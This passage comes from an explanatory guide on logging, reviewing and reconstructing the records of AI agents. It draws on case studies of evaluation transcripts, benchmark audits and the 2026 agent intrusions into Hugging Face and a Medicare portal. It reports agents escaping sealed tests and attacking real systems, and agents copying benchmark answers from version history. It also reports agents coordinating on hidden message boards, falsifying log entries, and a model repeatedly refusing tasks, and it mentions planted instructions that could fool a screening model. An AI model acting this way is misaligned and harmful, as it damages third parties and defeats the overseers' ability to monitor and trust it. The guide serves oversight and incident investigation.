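Some business customers avoid the problem through zero-retention terms, under which the model provider doesn't store prompts or answers after replying. OpenAI told customers that the preservation order didn't affect API traffic under such terms because there was nothing to preserve. The terms also protect against thieves and against curious employees at the provider. They often have exceptions, such as for legal duties or suspected abuse, so buyers should read them before assuming that nothing is stored.

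A provider that stores no text can't later confirm or contradict the customer's own log. Dai and colleagues could check their outside log against the model provider's stored calls, but a customer with zero retention would have no such copies. The provider also can't search past conversations for misuse that is visible only across many accounts. Zero-retention terms bind only the provider, so a shop whose harness keeps every transcript still holds all the customer data and has to produce the transcripts if a court asks for them.

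### Learning from conversations without reading them

Aggregate analysis gives up detail about individual conversations in order to show patterns across many. Anthropic's system for this, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, uses language models to read the conversations so that analysts don't have to:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
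2. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

On 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio's groups matched the true categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final output. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating spam, which was not visible from any single conversation. They excluded zero-retention customers from their study of how people use Claude.

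The 94% measures how well Clio sorts chats into topics, so it isn't evidence that Clio would detect a wrong refund. Clio discards small groups by design, so one misread slip among thousands of ordinary returns would be absorbed into a larger group or dropped. Its summaries can also mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to criticise every conversation will find a fault in each, however small. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a summary.

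Clio's privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is difficult to provide for free text. Anthropic later renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let three outside research teams commission studies of about 250,000 conversations each, giving them only the summaries and counts. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

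In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) assumed a stronger attacker, who can add their own conversations to the data. They attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical chats. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and were almost always right when they claimed to have found it. Clio's automated privacy check missed major leaks.

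Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study would sample them or what it would ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may have that information. The 65% figure shows that the Imperial College audit covers only the kind of attacker that Anthropic asked the specialists to imitate. It isn't an estimate of the risk to Claude's users, because it didn't come from an attack on the live system.

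### Controlling and recording access

Somebody investigating a single incident has to read the record itself, but the organisation can limit who reads it and how much they see. An engineer investigating a slow refund needs times and error codes, while an accountant needs amounts and approvals. Only a reviewer with an open case needs the full text, and the organisation can grant access to that one run for a few days, with a second person's approval. Somebody other than the reviewer should hold the decryption keys, so that the reviewer can't bypass this procedure alone.

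Each time someone reads a transcript, the system should record who opened it, when, and for which case. After *Pankki S*, the shop may need this record to answer a customer who asks when staff consulted their data and why. The shop can also compare the reads with its list of open cases each week and question any that don't match. Someone who doesn't read transcripts, such as the data protection officer, should control the access log so that those who do can't edit it.

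An access log records who opened a transcript but not what they did with the text afterwards. Bulk exports are the main danger, because one log entry may cover a million transcripts and nothing records who reads the copies. An organisation could forbid exports above a certain size or make exported copies expire.

### Recording less or recording everything

The case for recording less is that data an organisation never stored can't leak or be handed over. Access rules depend on people and laws, and both can change. A new owner may rewrite the rules, and the May 2025 order suspended OpenAI's deletion policy within a day. Much of the harm from a leak also falls on people who had no say in what the organisation kept, such as the customer in the email case.

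Supporters of full recording can point out that the people being recorded may need the evidence themselves. A customer accused of keeping 2,160 dollars, or a job applicant whom a system has rejected, usually can't prove what happened without the organisation's records. An organisation that deletes records early to protect privacy also deletes the evidence of its own mistakes. As with retention periods, nobody can tell in advance which detail will matter.

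The disagreement turns largely on whether access controls will hold for as long as the records exist. That favours a short life for sensitive content, with a hold for anything in dispute, and a longer one for the bare facts of what the agent did. For the furniture shop, the result might be:

| Data | How the shop records them | When they go |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | An identifier only | The secret is never stored |
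| Actions, amounts and approval times | In full, in the hash chain | After the longest period for disputes |
| Names and addresses | A pseudonym in the log, with the list of names kept separately | When the shop no longer needs to identify the customer |
| Scans, messages and tool output | Encrypted with a key for each customer, with a randomised hash in the log | After several months, unless there is a hold |
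| Who approved a refund | A staff number, with names available only for an open case | With the approval record |

This arrangement is weakest for mistakes that are discovered late. If a customer complains after two years, the shop can still show that its agent asked for 2,400 dollars and that staff member 12 approved it, but it will no longer have the text in which one chair became ten.

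## Reviewing records before anything is known to be wrong

The furniture shop's accountant noticed the 2,400-dollar refund after a week. If the document tool misread ten other slips that month and those customers said nothing, the evidence would stay in the shop's logs until it expired. Routine review means checking records that nobody has complained about, so that the shop can find such mistakes in time to fix the tool and ask for the money back.

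### A review procedure

People can't read every run, so a workable procedure combines cheap checks on all the runs with careful reading of a few:

1. Software applies fixed rules to every run, such as "flag any refund that differs from the amount the agent requested".
2. A language model reads the transcripts and answers specific questions about each one.
3. People read a random sample of all runs, including those that passed the first two checks.
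4. A named person decides what to do about each finding by a set deadline, and has the power to stop the agent.

The example rule would catch the staff member who changed 240 dollars to 2,400. It would miss the misread slip, because there the request and the payment match. A model that can read the scan might catch that error if asked to compare the number of chairs on the slip with the number in the refund. But transcripts contain text from outsiders, who could plant instructions in a document to make the screening model report no problems. Such instructions don't affect fixed rules on amounts and approvals, so the shop should keep those rules even if the model seems to make them redundant.

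The shop uses the random sample to measure what the other checks miss. Reviewing the sample conflicts with the privacy rule that only a reviewer with an open case may read full transcripts. The shop can open a case for each week's sample and grant access only to those runs.

Infosecurity Magazine recommends naming an owner for each question a reviewer might ask, such as who approved the agent or what it was allowed to do. The owner also needs to know when to stop a run. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June 2026 to suspicious activity by agents in a security test, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

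### How many runs to read

As with reruns, the chance that *n* random runs include at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the share of runs that contain it. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs to read for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

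At ten minutes a run, one person would need 500 hours, or about three months, to read 3,000 runs. In that time, a company with 10,000 runs a day, one in 1,000 of them faulty, would accumulate nearly 900 more faulty runs.

The formula also assumes that readers recognise a fault when they see it. If they caught only 37% of faults, as the groups of three did in Dai and colleagues' experiment, they would need about 8,100 runs instead of 3,000.

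Reviewers can do better by sampling where the fault could occur. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 daily runs involve a payment, and all ten of the day's faults are among them. Then 2% of the payment runs are faulty, so reading 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a fault. The company should still read a few of the other runs, since its idea of where faults occur may be wrong.

If a reviewer reads *n* runs and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are therefore less reassuring than they sound, because the fault rate could still be as high as 3%, which would be 300 faulty runs a day at this company.

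### False alarms

Screening every run avoids the sampling problem but creates another. Suppose the model that reads the transcripts catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Of the day's 10,000 runs, 10 are faulty and 9,990 are good. The model flags 9 of the faulty runs and about 200 of the good ones, so only 4% of its flags are real. In general, if *s* is the share of faults it catches and *f* is the share of good runs it flags, the share of flags that are real is

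ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Checking 209 flags a day at ten minutes each takes about 35 hours, more than four people's work. Reviewers who find nothing in 24 out of 25 flags will also be tempted to skim. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Running a second check on the flagged runs helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would flag 8 of the 9 real faults and only 4 of the 200 false alarms, leaving a reviewer about two hours' work. The two checks together would miss 19% of faults, compared with 10% for the first check alone. But two language models that read the same transcript are likely to share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

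The company can estimate *s* by planting runs with known faults among the real ones and counting how many of the planted runs the screen flags. Without that test, a day with no flags could mean that the agents did well or that the screen has stopped working.

### The UK AI Security Institute's transcript study

Much of the published evidence on transcript review comes from evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a series of tasks and software grades the results. The usual output is a pass rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published findings from its review of the transcripts behind its own pass rates.

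It had tested nine models from two developers, identified only as A and B, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each model made ten attempts at each task, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The researchers first read some of the failed attempts at ten tasks, then wrote programs to count what they had noticed. They recorded the length of each transcript, the kinds of message in it and how often the model called each tool. They also searched for specific phrases and had a language model label individual messages from some of the transcripts.

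Transcript length alone was enough to reveal the most serious problem. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The harness kept prompting B4 to continue, and B4 kept refusing, usually by entering its refusal in the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grading software recorded these attempts as failures, so B4's pass rate didn't distinguish refusing a task from being unable to do it.

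Other models gave up after some initial work. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and stopped calling tools. On ten tasks that no model solved, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of the messages from three of B's older models. The researchers also found that two of A's models hardly used their reasoning mode, although reasoning was set to a high level.

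The study doesn't show how many more tasks B4 would have solved if it had tried. The institute calls the results preliminary, and it only spot-checked the labels from the screening model. That model was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read a whole transcript, which makes faults that develop over many steps harder to find. Putting one question to 90 long transcripts cost about £30, so putting it to all 6,390 would have cost at most about £2,100. The searches for length and set phrases found the refusals and cost almost nothing.

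### Broken tasks

A fault in the test can also lower a score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Language models then judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, without being told its grade, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

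They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

The average agent reliably solved 10.4 of the original 50 tasks (20.8%) and 10 of the 25 that remained (40.0%). Removing 25 tasks that hardly any agent passed would roughly double the score even if nothing were wrong with them. The evidence that the tasks were broken therefore comes from the manual check, and the new score depends on that check.

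On 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. The transcripts also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

Other benchmarks have similar faults at lower rates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks for agents that operate a computer. Of the verdicts audited, 15.3% were wrong, mostly because of errors by the checking software. The rest of the wrong verdicts came from broken tasks.

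### Cheating

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks with a procedure much like the one above. Fixed rules flagged warning signs, such as commands that read a project's past versions. A language model then read every run, flagged or not, and judged whether the agent had earned the pass. A second model argued against that verdict, and a third settled disagreements.

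The audit distinguished violations from passes that were merely undeserved. To count as a violation, the transcript had to show a specific way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. One agent passed after putting seven working tests in a new file, although the task required an existing one. It should not have passed, but Luo and colleagues did not count this as cheating because the fault lay with the grading.

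The most common violation was copying the answer from the project's version history, which still contained the real developers' fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 committed violations on 12 of 49 tasks, and its later model Fable 5 committed them on 36 of the same 49. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 committed them on 2 of 104 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 71. The rate then fell in the newest models, to 4 of 36 tasks for Fable 5.1 and none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra.

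Much of this copying would have looked like growing skill if only the pass rate had been recorded. It is less clear that the newest models are more honest, because access to the version history and the internet varied between test runs. Luo and colleagues say that a change in configuration may explain part of the fall. *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine agents, found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the task can reduce cheating substantially but doesn't reliably prevent it.

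People found these judgements hard too. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs as legitimate, undeserved or cheating, and agreed on 31. The automated procedure matched them on all 31, which is encouraging, but these were the runs clear enough for two people to agree on. With only 31 runs tested, the procedure's error rate could be as high as about 9% even for clear cases.

A repair needs its own review, because replaying an old run tests only the route that the old agent took. In one task, the researchers removed the protected answer from the version history and replayed the recorded commands, which now failed. But when they ran new agents on the repaired task, one of seven attempts found another copy of the protected material elsewhere in the system.

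Some critics object that using models to review transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewing model can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing a long task. They also think the acceptable error depends on the purpose. A reviewer looking for deleted databases can tolerate false alarms, because there will be few enough to check by hand, but should try hard to avoid misses. Someone reporting how often agents cheat has to control both kinds of error, and should test the model's labels against human judgements on transcripts that were not used to write its instructions.

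### Anthropic's search of past evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic found serious incidents in records it had held for up to three months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched them because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off.

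It started reading transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified its evaluation partner, Irregular, and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but could reach only two of them at first. It published its account on 30 July.

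The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six contained unauthorised access to real systems:

- In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials it then captured.
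- In one run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the machines were connected.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had routinely read a random 3,000 of these runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

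1 − (1 − 3,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 12%

It would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. A screen with a 2% false-alarm rate would have produced about 2,800 false flags alongside the real ones.

A fixed rule on network traffic would have suited this fault much better. A sealed test should make no outside connections, so even one is worth investigating, and there would be few false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

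Once reviewers knew what to look for, they needed only a day to search records going back to April, which suggests that the incidents had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked for them. The result is a minimum, because Anthropic doesn't say how many such incidents its search might have missed. The search also covered only one kind of fault. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions on their own.

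### The Medicare portal

Another case from 2026 shows how much time can pass after a review succeeds. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages the government released in November. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It entered the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data.

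| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 4 |

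OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Even a screen that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms per billion runs. This may account for some of the first 54 days, but not for the next 29, when OpenAI had already recorded the incident and the portal was still open to the same attack.

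The email then went to an address for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They saw it on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began validating it on Monday. The Prime Minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI's email was accurate enough for the agency to confirm the vulnerability, but nobody had arranged for it to reach a person who could close the portal that day.

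OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agency went through its own logs to check that the AI agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay, and that the investigation would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach.

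## Reconstructing an incident from its records

A routine review or an outside complaint can show that something went wrong. Working out how it happened is a separate job, and it usually goes best in this order:

1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs or resets the systems that hold them.
2. Define the scope, meaning the questions, the dates and the systems to examine.
3. Collect records from sources that don't depend on one another.
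4. Align the clocks.
5. Build a timeline in which every entry points to a record.
6. Link each action to whoever or whatever took it.
7. Estimate coverage, the share of relevant activity that the records contain.
8. Test the integrity of the records.
9. State what remains unknown.

One person could reconstruct the furniture shop's refund in an afternoon, but reconstructing the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face took three organisations several weeks. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in software. Agents got out of the sealed test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

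Each organisation published its own reconstruction. Hugging Face published a first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a detailed one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

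### Preserving the records

Preserving evidence often conflicts with stopping the damage. Responders want to wipe a compromised machine and start again, but investigators need it as it was. The usual solution is to copy the machine before wiping it.

While Hugging Face's staff were shutting the intruder out, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from the server the agents had been working from, which belonged to neither company. Hugging Face based its reconstruction on those logs. They might have been lost if the staff had only asked for the server to be switched off.

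OpenAI's record is more mixed. On 5 July, before the intrusion, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service that supplied them with software packages. It took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Agents had also been using the service to leave one another messages, and none of these were on the replacement that OpenAI started the next day. Wijk and colleagues later saw only one transcript from before the replacement. For the rest of that period, they had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

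OpenAI copied the new set of messages on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights over the service again, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely but can't rule it out.

Securing evidence can also prevent investigators from using it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that drove most of the attack, which was sensible for safety, but the outside investigators then could not run the model to test how it would have behaved under different instructions.

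### Defining the scope

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions on 29 July. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period to be covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June as the day agents first gained administrator access to the package service. Checking that date was out of scope, as were the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

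This scope suits an inquiry into what the agents did. It is much less suited to finding out how long there had been warning signs, because they began in May. OpenAI's own report covers that period, so OpenAI is the main source on whether it should have acted earlier. Whoever commissions an investigation should record who chose each limit on its scope and why, so that readers don't assume it covered the whole incident.

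### Collecting from independent sources

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the outside server; its own platform logs | Transcripts, security alerts, stored files | Transcripts and messages supplied by OpenAI |
| Best placed to show | What reached Hugging Face's systems | When OpenAI noticed, and what it did | How the agents reasoned and cooperated |
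| Main limit | No access to the agents' full reasoning | Examining its own conduct | Relied on OpenAI for data |

Hugging Face matched the commands in the agents' logs with entries in its platform logs. A command's appearance in both is good evidence that the agent issued it and the platform received it, since each side kept its own records.

Wijk and colleagues had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI supplied the evidence. They analysed it independently and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

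The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In return, the report could open with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important. According to that statement, nothing important to the conclusions is missing except where the text notes it.

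The investigators also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions. They stand by their findings, but a reader can reasonably rely more on their counts and quotations than on their descriptive wording.

Some evidence was also public. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-intelligence company's automatic monitoring found 544 files that the agents had left in two public repositories, and copied 510 of them. The company's upload times cover a small part of the incident, about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face produced the copies.

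In September, outside researchers recovered a much larger collection, more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code, from public web links. They published it in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings and told the researchers that it duplicated pieces the company already had. But Hugging Face had not known about the links, which had stayed online for over two months. Investigators should look for such traces early because they are evidence and may contain live passwords.

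### Aligning the clocks

When two machines' clocks disagree, an investigator can correct for the difference, as in the delivery example. Wijk and colleagues had a harder problem, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. Individual actions had no timestamps, and many runs lasted for days. OpenAI told them it could not recover the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

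The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example because it asked its computer for the date. They assumed that the entries between two such moments were evenly spaced. If the agent saw the time *t*₁ at entry *i*₁ and *t*₂ at entry *i*₂, the estimate for entry *i* is

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (i − i₁) / (i₂ − i₁)

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 15:00 at entry 220. If we assume the entries were evenly spaced, we estimate that entry 130 came at 14:15. But if one command just after entry 100 ran for 40 minutes and the other entries shared the remaining 20 equally, entry 130 came at about 14:45. This method works best when an agent saw the time often and no single step took very long.

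They tested the method by hiding times they knew and estimating them from the surrounding ones. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls, which served as a separate check. They concluded that the estimates were quite accurate in most cases. But even if all 20 had matched, a random sample of that size would be compatible with bad estimates for up to about 14% of all actions. The method also seemed to have placed one event before the message board existed, so they decided that the event's date or classification must be wrong.

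Estimates like these are accurate enough to chart activity hour by hour, but too rough to tell which of two agents made a discovery first if the times are a few minutes apart.

### Building the timeline

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its reconstruction. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into some 6,280 clusters, an average of just under three actions each. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. Grouping gives a reader fewer items to follow, but each cluster should link to the original entries so that somebody can check whether they belong together.

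The main events, including those inside OpenAI, were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the package service |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
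| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; OpenAI takes the package service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
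| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their two investigations |

Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' activity on the outside server. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face from 11 July. Both dates can be right, so investigators should define what counts as the start of a timeline.

The sources also agree that activity surged on the third day, 11 July. Hugging Face's replay shows a spike in actions that day, and Wijk and colleagues, using data from OpenAI, found that messages between the agents peaked then too. Because the two counts come from different companies' systems, a fault in one company's records is unlikely to explain the surge.

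### Using AI to read the logs

Hugging Face used AI agents to read the full log of the intruder's actions, put the events in order and list the passwords and keys involved. It reports that this took hours instead of the usual days. The hosted commercial models it tried first refused the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines. This also kept the intruder's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company.

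Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, but OpenAI could switch them off for the investigation. A company that is only a customer may not be able to get them switched off.

The transcripts required much more reading than Hugging Face's log. Many contained several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read 1,300 transcripts of only one million tokens each. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and these agents often managed other agents. The $400,000 of credits comes to about $300 a transcript.

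The agents searched the whole set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or trying to warn a human. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, examined some of the transcripts further and wrote up its conclusions.

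The investigators describe several errors:

- One agent left out a large amount of data when it drew an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed falsified entries that a later, more specific search found.

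The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. An investigator who read only the summaries would have thought the incident much less serious than it was.

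GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack it was analysing, which adds a further difficulty. Wijk and colleagues did not see it lie in its analysis, but say they might have missed it if it had. Hugging Face avoided this problem by luck, because it chose its model before anyone knew which ones were involved.

The AI agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three investigators could read, and the investigators had little time to use the results of several of the twelve searches. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that the investigation would have been hopeless in six days without the agents.

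An investigator can reduce these risks by requiring every claim to cite the entries that support it and by planting known events among the records, as in routine review. A person should read the original entries for the findings that matter most.

### Linking actions to actors

On 16 July Hugging Face knew a good deal about what the intruder had done but could not identify the model or its operator. OpenAI did not know that it was involved. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

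A separate inquiry revealed the connection. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity in the company's research systems. Responders traced it to an account with an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials among the files agents had left there. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) picks this out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

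According to OpenAI, two credentials matched. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together these matches left little doubt, though any one might have had an innocent explanation, because each company had found them separately before they compared notes.

Identifying individual agents was harder. The messages on the board were stored together in a package service that all the agents shared, and Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts for the text of each message to find out who wrote it. They also used the names the agents had given themselves, which caused some confusion. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent coordinating many of the others.

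They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the internal research model and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's statement that the research model was the main cause. The figure of 700 depends on what an AI classifier counted as taking part, so it is less exact than a count of log entries.

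### Estimating coverage

An investigator can estimate how complete a log is by checking how many events from another source appear in it, since missing records can't be counted directly. Suppose the furniture shop's harness logged 900 refunds, its email server logged 800 refund confirmations, and 720 refunds appear in both. The harness has 720 of the 800 refunds known from the email server, so its coverage is about 90%.

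The same figures give an estimate of the total. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers in the two logs and *m* is the number in both, then

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two logs together contain 980 different refunds, so about 20 are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that a refund missing from one log is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. If a power cut stopped both logs for an hour, more than 20 refunds will be missing from both.

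Wijk and colleagues used the first part of this method. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93. For another six it found the agent responsible but not the action, often because the transcript had stopped early or lost a section when the agent's computer was reset. It couldn't trace one message at all. (The published breakdown of these results adds up to 101, so one message seems to appear twice.)

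From this they estimate that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. The first estimate rests on 99 out of a sample of 100, which puts the agents' true share above about 95%, so the sample doesn't quite support "well over". The second rests on 93 out of 100, which is compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%. A separate calculation, which put losses from computer resets at 3% to 4% of activity, is consistent with that range.

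An earlier stage of the investigation shows why such an estimate is needed. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they took 15 messages about the attack and looked for their authors in the set, they found only three. A more careful search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

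OpenAI responded by supplying nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the earlier set. It had selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The larger set changed both the numbers and the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some transcripts contained falsified entries, and they could not follow how the agents' joint projects had developed until then.

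Even the final estimate applies only to the message board. An agent that took part in the attack but never mentioned the board would be missing from the transcripts, and the test would not detect the omission. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of their unauthorised communication through the package service. Wijk and colleagues think other services carried only a small share, though they didn't check OpenAI's figure carefully.

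### Testing integrity

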